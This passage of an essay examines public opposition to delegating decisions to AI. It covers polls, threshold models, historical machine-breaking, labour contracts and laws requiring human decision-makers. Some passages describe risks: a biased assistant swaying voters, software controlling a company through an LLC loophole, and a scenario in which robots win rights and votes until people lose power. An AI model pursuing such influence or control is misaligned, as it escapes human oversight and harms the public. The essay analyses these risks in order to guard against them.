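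People who want AI slowed down also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. Agreement across party lines makes a law easier to pass in principle, but a party gains most from an issue on which voters prefer it to its opponent, and so far neither party has that advantage on AI.

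### Which decisions people would give up

Americans have much firmer views about particular decisions than about AI in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on a loan, a job, a college place, parole or a patient's priority for treatment. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, said that AI should play no part in it. For hiring, 34 per cent would let AI assist. The researchers recruited people online without random sampling and weighted the answers to match the population, so the exact figures are less reliable than those of the polls above. However, only very bad sampling could hide a majority in favour of letting AI make the final decision on loans.

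Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 adults about contact with human staff. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reports that more than 73 per cent wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Such a right would not necessarily mean that a person made the decisions. A benefits office could employ a sympathetic clerk to explain what the program had decided, and many people might be satisfied.

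Gallup found in 2026 that the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people had fallen by five to seven percentage points for driving, financial advice and medical advice. Opinion on hiring recommendations barely moved. The results for driving and hiring fit the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, since people want to be treated as individuals when someone judges them for a job. The result for medical advice fits less well, because people want personal treatment there too.

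Public opposition to automated loan decisions has not kept machines out of lending. Many American banks already approve or refuse credit cards automatically, and applicants seldom learn how the decision was made. Banks have little reason to change a practice when the people who object to it can't see it. In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. If companies had to do so, people would know which practices to object to.

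### Opinion outside the United States

Concern is lower in many other countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compared 25 countries. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The median was 34 per cent. Results of the European polls on giving parliamentary seats to an AI varied just as widely, which supports Jedlička's view that countries will respond differently.

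The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, based its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* on seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. According to its summary of the findings, *How the World Lives with AI*, people trusted AI tools but distrusted the companies that build them. A growing number were using AI at work even though they believed it would make good jobs harder to find.

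### Using AI while opposing it

The same contradiction appears in America. According to Rutgers, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in summer 2026, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Familiarity doesn't seem to have reassured people much, since 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

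Some of this use is unwilling. In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said that their job required them to use AI. These workers can vote against AI and still delegate to it at work, and the handover depends more on what they do at work than on how they vote. People can also disapprove of AI while choosing to use it. In the ABC poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. People who think their own use is harmless have no reason to stop, even if they think other people's use is harmful.

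The heaviest users trust the industry more. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that the 18 per cent of Americans who used AI several times a day trusted the heads of AI companies more than Congress, by 44 to 34 per cent. Among all adults, only 13 per cent trusted those executives "a lot". If use causes trust, opposition should shrink as more people become heavy users. But people who already trusted AI may have taken it up sooner, and the Johns Hopkins researchers found that daily users also wanted regulation. The views of young people also give reason to doubt that use builds trust. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 or over, although the young are hardly less used to it.

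### Why opposition erupts or fizzles

Polls are a poor guide to whether people will act on their opinions. The *Los Angeles Times* article quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears for his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He wouldn't start a movement, though he might join one that already had a million members.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter turned this difference between people into a model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before she does. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers who might walk out over a new lending program, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The officer with threshold 0 walks out alone. The one with threshold 1 sees her leave and follows, which is enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have walked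 out.

If a single officer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first officer still walks out, but nobody follows, because the next two officers are each waiting for two others to leave. The walkout ends with one person, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. In Granovetter's version the crowd is about to riot, and he imagines newspapers reporting a mob of radicals before the change and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens after it.

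The even spread of thresholds makes the example unusually sensitive to small changes, but Granovetter found a similar jump with thresholds that follow a bell curve. Each person acts once the number of people who have already acted reaches their threshold, and the process stops when nobody new joins. Among 100 people with an average threshold of 25, about four end up acting if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 13. The wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, and when they act, the total becomes high enough for others to join.

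Two towns could therefore give pollsters identical answers and then behave quite differently, so we can't tell from the autumn polls whether America is close to a large movement against AI. This is why Jedlička cites Granovetter when he says that upheavals surprise even the people who take part in them.

The model assumes that everyone can see how many others have acted, and that each person's action carries equal weight. But people are influenced more by friends than by strangers, and a bank can raise thresholds by dismissing the first officer who leaves. Organisations can lower thresholds by letting people commit together. A union does this with a strike vote, so that nobody has to walk out first, and a referendum does the same for voters. Someone still has to call the vote, but that takes a few determined people rather than a hundred who must each act in turn.

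### Machine-breakers

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who had no legal union and no vote. From 1811, they broke machines that threatened their wages or trade, including knitting frames in Nottinghamshire, power looms in Lancashire and shearing frames in Yorkshire. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a time. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

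The Luddite revolt in Yorkshire may have delayed individual mill owners, but it didn't stop the machines from spreading or save the shearmen's trade. According to contemporary figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of mechanical shears in the county rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, when about a third of the 3,378 shearmen had no work.

The farm labourers of southern and eastern England did better than the Luddites, with fewer advantages. In 1830 they began destroying the threshing machines that took away their winter work, and signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 387 broken machines. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But threshing machines did not return to these counties on the old scale for many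 years, and Hobsbawm and Rudé judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Jedlička writes that the direct impact of such episodes is often short-lived, which fits the Luddites better than Swing.

Farmers had less to lose by giving in to protesters than mill owners did. Labour was cheap, and a farmer who put men out of work in winter had to help support them through local taxes, so a threshing machine saved him little. Some farmers took their machines apart themselves. Protesters can stop a machine that barely pays for itself much more easily than one that gives its owner a decisive advantage, and most firms expect AI to give them that advantage.

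The riots also spread much as Granovetter's model suggests. Toke Aidt and colleagues traced them from parish to parish in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (2022), and found that news of them travelled more through personal and trading contacts than through newspapers. Local organisers also helped them spread. Labourers seem to have joined when they heard that people like them had.

### Writers and dockworkers

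Unions have recently won limits on machines by legal means. In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days over pay, AI and several other issues. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios may not treat an AI as a writer or require writers to use one. Studios must disclose when material they give writers came from an AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

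The contract protected the writers' credit and pay, which an AI's draft might otherwise have reduced. It did not stop AI companies from training models on scripts, though the Guild reserved the right to object. It also could not bind anyone outside the studios that signed it, such as a person who makes films at home with AI and puts them online. The contract lasted only three years, so writers have to defend the limits at each renewal as the machines improve.

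American dockworkers won stricter limits on automation. In October 2024 some 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They returned to work after a provisional deal on pay, and in early 2025 approved a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment. Ports may still add partly automated cranes but must keep union jobs alongside them. Donald Trump had publicly sided with the union, saying that the savings from automation were nowhere near worth the harm to workers.

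The dockworkers are few, but almost nothing gets into the eastern half of the country by sea without them. This qualifies the reply Kulveit and colleagues could make to Jedlička. Workers' bargaining power doesn't fall in proportion to their share of the work. If machines do 95 per cent of a job but the rest still needs people, those people can stop all of it. They lose that power when the employer can do without them, which full automation would allow. This may explain why the union cared so much about banning it.

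The contract also works like the penalty in the game between the two banks. It covers all the large ports on the two coasts, so none of them loses business to a neighbour that has automated further. But ports elsewhere can still take some of the cargo, and after 2030 the employers may decide to accept a long strike in order to bring in robots, which can't strike.

### The data-centre ballots

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on various local measures to restrict the building of data centres, and approved them in many places.

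In a poll that ABC News reported, 66 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community.

Data centres are unusually easy to oppose because, unlike a lending program, they need a site, water and a grid connection, and local voters or councils often have formal authority over at least one of these. This fits well with Jedlička's idea that resistance needs an opening. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that most new centres are planned for rural areas, and in the ABC poll rural residents were the most opposed, at 78 per cent.

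The ballots are weaker evidence of resistance to a handover. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These are present harms, and a social singularity would have to be caused by what people expect from advanced AI, so the votes don't qualify as one. Voters might have approved some of the data centres if they had been quiet and clean and had paid for their own power, even if they ran the same models.

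The measures can stop or delay projects in the places that passed them. A developer can look for a town that wants the tax revenue, or build abroad, though either would take some time and money. If refusals spread to whole states, chips and power would become harder to get, and the people who control them would gain influence over how fast AI improves. But the machines already running would still decide who gets a credit card. To change that, voters would need rules about the decisions machines make, as well as rules about buildings.

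### Whether AI could weaken the opposition

AI could also be used to talk people out of their opposition. A developer could have a chatbot talk to every resident of a town before a vote, for far less than canvassers would cost. The residents' committee could do the same, though probably with a smaller budget.

An assistant that quietly favoured its maker's interests would be more worrying, because its users wouldn't know there was anything to resist. So far, few people consult AI about their vote. Labow reports that 21 per cent of Americans had used it, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. A biased assistant could still change the result of a close vote, and its influence would grow as more people asked it for advice.

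Chatbots may also harden people's existing views. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that AI reinforces beliefs more strongly than social media. If so, an assistant that agrees with its users would make supporters of AI more enthusiastic and opponents more hostile, so it would do little to help a company win over its opponents.

Affection for machines could sway people who aren't persuaded by arguments. Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and drew comfort from them while their mothers were away. He thinks such bonds could lead some people to defend AI in public, though others may come to resent a machine that restricts them.

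A movement that relies on people following each other could be more sensitive to persuasion than a vote, because the outcome depends on whose mind changes. In the example of the 100 loan officers, persuading one officer to wait for a second colleague kept 99 people at their desks.

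## Laws that require a human decision-maker

A law can keep people in charge of a decision long after those who campaigned for the law have lost interest. Several such laws exist, though legislators wrote most of them for purposes other than preventing a handover to machines. How well each one protects human control depends on whom it requires to decide, what counts as deciding, and who can enforce it.

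### Company directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts every company under a board of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person" (a human being). California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*.

A Delaware company that replaced all its staff with machines would therefore still need one human director. She could make decisions by voting at a meeting or consenting in writing, including by email. These provisions don't require her to understand what she approves, though judges have partly imposed that requirement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with hardly any preparation.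 The following year, the legislature let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so.

The code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Software is neither an officer nor an employee, but a finance chief who forwards its recommendation is an officer, so directors can rely on the report. A director who always approves such recommendations is in little legal danger unless she has reason to distrust them. Shareholders enforce the rules by suing directors or voting them out, and they have little reason to do either while the software makes them money.

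In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL was not legally a director, but the firm's managing partner later said that the board made no investment without its support. Daeenabi argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that American companies should be free to appoint AI directors. Few companies need that freedom if they can give an algorithm a veto without making it a director.

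### Machines as legal persons

Only a legal person can own property, sign a contract or sue in its own name. Human beings, companies and cities are legal persons, but AI systems are not.

Three American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so first, in 2022. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, local councils and the legislature to grant or recognise personhood for AI, plants, land or the weather. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software and every type of machine from the definition of "person" in its code. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, records votes on the Tennessee bill of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate.

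Other states are often wrongly said to have enacted a ban. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota, but Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) explains that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a ban in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no progress after 21 April. Ohio's bill has not become law either.

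Fear of handing control to machines explains only some of this legislation. The sponsor in Idaho warned of orangutans with rights and a tree that owned itself, and a bill in Washington State followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. The sponsors in Tennessee did cite robot chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

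The bans restrain courts and councils more than they restrain legislatures. Utah's legislature has forbidden itself to grant personhood to AI, but a later legislature can repeal the statute by an ordinary majority, and a court could strike it down. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

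The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws expires, even though AI researchers in one survey gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. It suggests a ban that lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it. That would make them look at the evidence again, but machines could also gain rights if legislators did nothing.

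None of the bans stops a program without rights from refusing every loan application in Tennessee. They do make it harder for machines to own what they earn, and such ownership is one of the two ways Millidge's capital owners could lose their wealth to machines.

### Europe's right to a human

The European Union comes closer to regulating the loan decision itself. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

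A lender can get round this by buying a score from another company and calling it advice. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. If that was right, nobody owed her a full explanation, since SCHUFA had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

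The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the crucial fact that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges looked for real authority and ignored the lender's formal right to decide. But they did not say how often a lender must depart from the scores to avoid drawing strongly on them. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

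Article 22 also has wide exceptions. A bank may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can still contest the result and have a person step in, but only if she asks. Suppose a bank's program refuses 20,000 of 100,000 applicants, 2 per cent of those refused ask for a human, and the human reverses a quarter of the refusals reviewed. Human review would then change 100 decisions, or one in a thousand.

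National data protection authorities enforce the article and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can also go to court. Most Americans polled said they wanted something similar.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a bank could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among the member states dropped the change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The European Parliament has not settled its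 own, and Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* reports that the members leading the work there want the committees to vote before February 2027. The existing text applies until the Parliament and the member states agree.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit assessment and hiring. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reverse or ignore its output, and stop it. A firm that uses the system must give this job to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.

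Article 14 of the EU AI Act would allow a program to decide every application while an officer only watched, though Article 22 of the GDPR might not. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. If each of them caught 13.6 per cent of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the pair would catch about 25 per cent, or fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

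These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

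A bank that installs a lending program in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 as long as it leaves the design alone, which gives it a reason to keep an outdated program. The exemption may matter less for modern AI, which developers change often, but regulators will have to decide which changes are significant. National authorities will do most of the enforcement and can fine a firm up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

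### Nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi did not define human control in their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, and no court can enforce the statement. It is a sentence in official accounts of their meeting, so a later leader could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

The Lima statement also covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings that might prompt it. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further and promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends that promise to warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. He had no power to launch anything, but his superiors depended on what he told them. A government could replace an officer in his position with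 a program and still comply with the Lima statement.

### Someone to sue

Courts have a practical reason not to hold a machine responsible for its decisions, because it can't pay damages or go to prison. If victims could blame only the program, they would get no compensation, and its owner would have less reason to be careful. Legislators have started to stop companies from blaming their AI. A California law described in Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. Cody Maynard, who sponsored an Oklahoma bill to prohibit AI personhood, similarly told the Kiowa County Press in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents "onto the AI".

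Liability law requires someone to pay for damage, but that person need not have made the decision that caused it. Suppose a taxi company's human drivers cause $3,000 of damage per car each year, and self-driving software would cause $600. An insurer that charges in proportion to the damage will charge five times as much to cover the human drivers. The company is liable for every crash either way, so the lower premium gives it a strong reason to use the software. Liability therefore slows delegation while machines are worse than people or insurers can't estimate the risk, but speeds it up once a machine has a good record.

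Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that if machines diagnose better than physicians, malpractice law could eventually make it negligent not to use them. A doctor who wrongly overruled the machine would have to defend herself in court, while one who followed it could say she had used the best method available. They fear that hospitals would then lose the human expertise needed to check the machines.

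### Whether the required human has any control

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some require that officials be allowed to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. An agency can escape the first kind of rule by adding a person who approves everything. The other two assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green found little evidence that they can. People often defer to bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help.

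Green concludes that such rules can do harm, because an agency can answer critics of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it. He would require the agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the task and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is the kind of test he has in mind, and an agency whose staff did as badly as those testers would struggle to show that its oversight works.

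I think his objection is weaker against the review that a customer can demand under Article 22. An officer who rechecks one contested refusal has more time for it than one who approves four hundred files a day, and the customer can give her information that the program didn't have. Appeals also create a record that a judge can examine, and courts have stopped governments from using several algorithms. But an appeal helps only people who know that their refusal was automated and have the energy to object.

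A human decision-maker required by law can also end up taking the blame when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names such a person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

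In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but her job was to watch a machine that seldom needed intervention, which people do badly. A law that requires a loan officer's signature could put the officer in the same position, answerable for decisions she has no time to study.

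AI agents make it harder to work out where in a process the legally required human belongs. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, warns that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe. If an agent gathers an applicant's records, decides which ones matter and drafts a refusal, most of the choices have been made before an official approves the draft. The SCHUFA judgment gives courts a way to treat those earlier steps as the decision, but only if someone brings a case.

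### A company that software runs

The American bans on AI personhood leave companies as legal persons, and software might be able to control one. The law professor Shawn Bayern explained how in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), using the limited liability company, or LLC, which needs no board of directors. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, or owner. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, and she gives the company some money. Then she resigns, under a clause that lets the company continue without members. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but the program makes its choices.

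In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts that this would work but considers it dangerous. He expects such companies to do best at crime, where a controller who can't go to prison has the greatest advantage. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. No single government could easily stop the practice, because companies can move their registration to another state or country, and governments compete for registrations.

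In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer doubts that the law lets a machine control an LLC with no human members. LLC statutes assume that a company has members, and many dissolve a company that has none. Bayern thinks that an operating agreement could override this in some states, or that two LLCs could own each other. But a judge might refuse to accept a result that no legislator intended. In practice, banks also ask which human is behind an account, and a court can freeze a company's assets whoever runs it.

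A program with money might not need the loophole, because it could pay a person to own the company and sign whatever the program proposed. The company would look like an ordinary business. Utah's ban would probably not apply in either case, because a court would be recognising the company and not the AI. The Ohio bill goes further and would bar AI from leading a business or owning property, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). That would close Bayern's route in Ohio, but an official would still struggle to prove that a paid owner was taking orders from software.

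### What robot voters would need

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes, as a possibility to avoid, a future in which people hand control to machines through the law. Robots become common helpers from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. The robots argue for their own rights, partly because people trained them to. Some places grant them rights and let them stand for office, and some ban owning them as a form of slavery. In 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons, and people become a minority of both consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve without anyone having intended to kill them.

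In the United States, this would take several separate legal changes.

| Step | What stands in the way | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots become legal persons | No state recognises them, and three rule it out | State legislators, or judges in states without a ban |
| Robots own themselves | They are their owners' property | Legislators, who might have to compensate the owners |
| Robots become citizens | Citizenship law covers only human beings | Congress and the president |
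| Robots vote | States limit voting to human adults | State legislators and, in most states, voters in a referendum |
| Robots sit in Congress | Members must be at least 25 and have been citizens for seven years | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states |

Without the last change, a robot built in 2027 could not enter the House of Representatives until 2052. Only humans could cast these votes until robots gained the right to vote, so a country could reach this outcome only if people repeatedly chose it. That looks unlikely, given how few Americans would let AI decide even on a loan. But parliaments of men gave women the vote, and a generation that grew up with robot friends might see the case as similar.

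Giving robots the vote would differ from giving it to women, because factories could rapidly increase the number of robots. Suppose a country has 200 million human voters and gives the vote to 4 million robots, whose number doubles every year. Robots would outnumber human voters after six years, but people could lose the power to reverse the decision much sooner. If 55 per cent of human voters wanted to take the vote back and 45 per cent didn't, the human majority for repeal would be 20 million. Robots voting together could defeat it after three years, when there would be 32 million of them.

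In the story, before any AI can stand for election, human politicians all but promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. This step needs no legal change, because constitutions require members of parliament to be human but don't require them to make their own decisions. Almost nobody voted for the candidates who made such promises in Brighton and Cheyenne, but if a more popular politician made one and won, no court would have grounds to remove her for keeping it.

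## Taking control back after a handover

A society that regretted handing decisions to machines would have to agree to end the handover and then find people able to do the work. A parliament could repeal a law that let machines decide on loans, for example, but lenders would still have to train loan officers. Governments and companies have withdrawn decisions from computers before, usually after those decisions had hurt people, and these cases give some idea of how hard it would be to reverse a handover.

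### Low influence and permanent loss

People who have little influence now may still be able to regain it, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two quantities. H measures, from 0 to 1, how much say people have in important decisions at a given time. Q is the probability that people keep their influence or eventually recover it once a dangerous process, such as mass delegation, has begun. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q. There is no agreed scale for H, and the paper does not estimate Q.

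Counting the decisions that machines make today measures only H. A country where machines decide almost every loan, permit and diagnosis has a low H, but its Q might be 0.95 if it still trains doctors and could switch the machines off within a year. Another country that leaves most decisions to people has a high H, but if it is closing its medical schools and signing contracts that it can't cancel, its Q might be 0.4.

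Waiting can't show that a loss of control is permanent either, because people who have not regained control by 2060 might still do so in 2061. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery at every later date. Butler did not do this when he took people's inability to go back as proof of their servitude.

Even a falling Q can be misleading. Suppose ten countries would start a handover and eight of them would recover from it, so Q is 0.8. If better laws stop five of those eight from starting, only three of the remaining five would recover, and Q drops to 0.6, although no additional country has lost control.

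### Two networks that never took charge

Soviet officials stopped a computer network before any of their decisions were handed to it. From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov planned OGAS, which would have linked a computing centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. It was meant to collect data from the whole economy and help plan it. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), attributes its failure mainly to rivalry between institutions. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, did not want a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, to gain power through the network. When the Politburo discussed the plan in October 1970, he argued for a much smaller project and won. Ministries then built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

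Garbuzov was protecting his ministry, and the Soviet public had no say. But his success shows that officials acting out of self-interest can block a handover as long as the plan needs their cooperation.

Chile's Project Cybersyn got further. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a system for running the industries it was nationalising. Factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. Beer wanted each factory to have time to solve a problem itself before the system alerted anyone higher up. Eden Medina describes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) how the telex network helped the government keep supplies moving when truck owners went on strike in October 1972. But the computer only gave warnings, and the control room was still a prototype when the army overthrew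 Allende on 11 September 1973. The new rulers abandoned the project.

The coup shows that force can end a computer system quickly, but it did not give Chileans more control over their economy, since the dictatorship lasted until 1990. Machines had not gained real authority in either country, so these cases are better evidence about preventing a handover than about undoing one.

### Formulas that decided about people

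Australia's government handed decisions to a formula in its Robodebt scheme, which looked for people who had received too much social security. The formula took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported for each one. If the average was higher and she couldn't disprove it, she received a bill. Suppose she earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The formula would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 in income.

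According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The scheme survived its first crisis because officials misled the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the responsible department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, then resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded that April that it complied with the law. The department in charge of social policy had held legal advice since 2014 that the kind of averaging the scheme used might be unlawful, and the commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General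 advised that parts of the averaging broke the law. Two months later the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and conceded a test case in court.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a more advanced program, though people did more of the damage. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that from 2013 the tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors, and counted not being Dutch as a risk factor. When a parent scored high, the authorities stopped her payments, and an official reviewed her file without knowing why the model had picked it. A missing signature could be enough for the official to demand all the money back, often tens of thousands of euros.

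The Dutch National Ombudsman told a parliamentary inquiry that these choices "were not automated decisions," according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). Officials and judges had read the law to mean that a parent could lose her whole benefit over one gap in the paperwork. The highest administrative court abandoned that reading in October 2019, according to BTW Media. The government resigned in January 2021.

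Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received from Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state gave this decision to an algorithm. *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016) reports that 47 per cent of patients lost hours. One was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, whose care fell from 46 to 35 hours a week. A federal judge restored her hours until the state explained its reasons in writing. Other patients had to wait for further lawsuits. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of it (Associated Press, 2018).

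In 2020 British ministers overrode a grading model within days of its results. They had cancelled school exams because of Covid-19, and the regulator Ofqual set A-level grades in England with a statistical model based largely on each school's past results and on how teachers ranked their pupils. When the results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government let them have their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

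Companies can reverse a decision without a court order or a protest. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and said later that year that the assistant was doing the work of 853 people.

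| Case | Who delegated, or tried to | Who objected | What ended it | How long it took | Harm before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS | Soviet planners | Finance ministry | Politburo chose a smaller plan | 8 years from the first proposal | None |
| Cybersyn | Chile's government | Its political opponents | Coup | About 2 years | None known |
| Robodebt | Australian ministers | Recipients, lawyers, some officials | Legal advice and a test case | Over 4 years | A$751 million wrongly collected |
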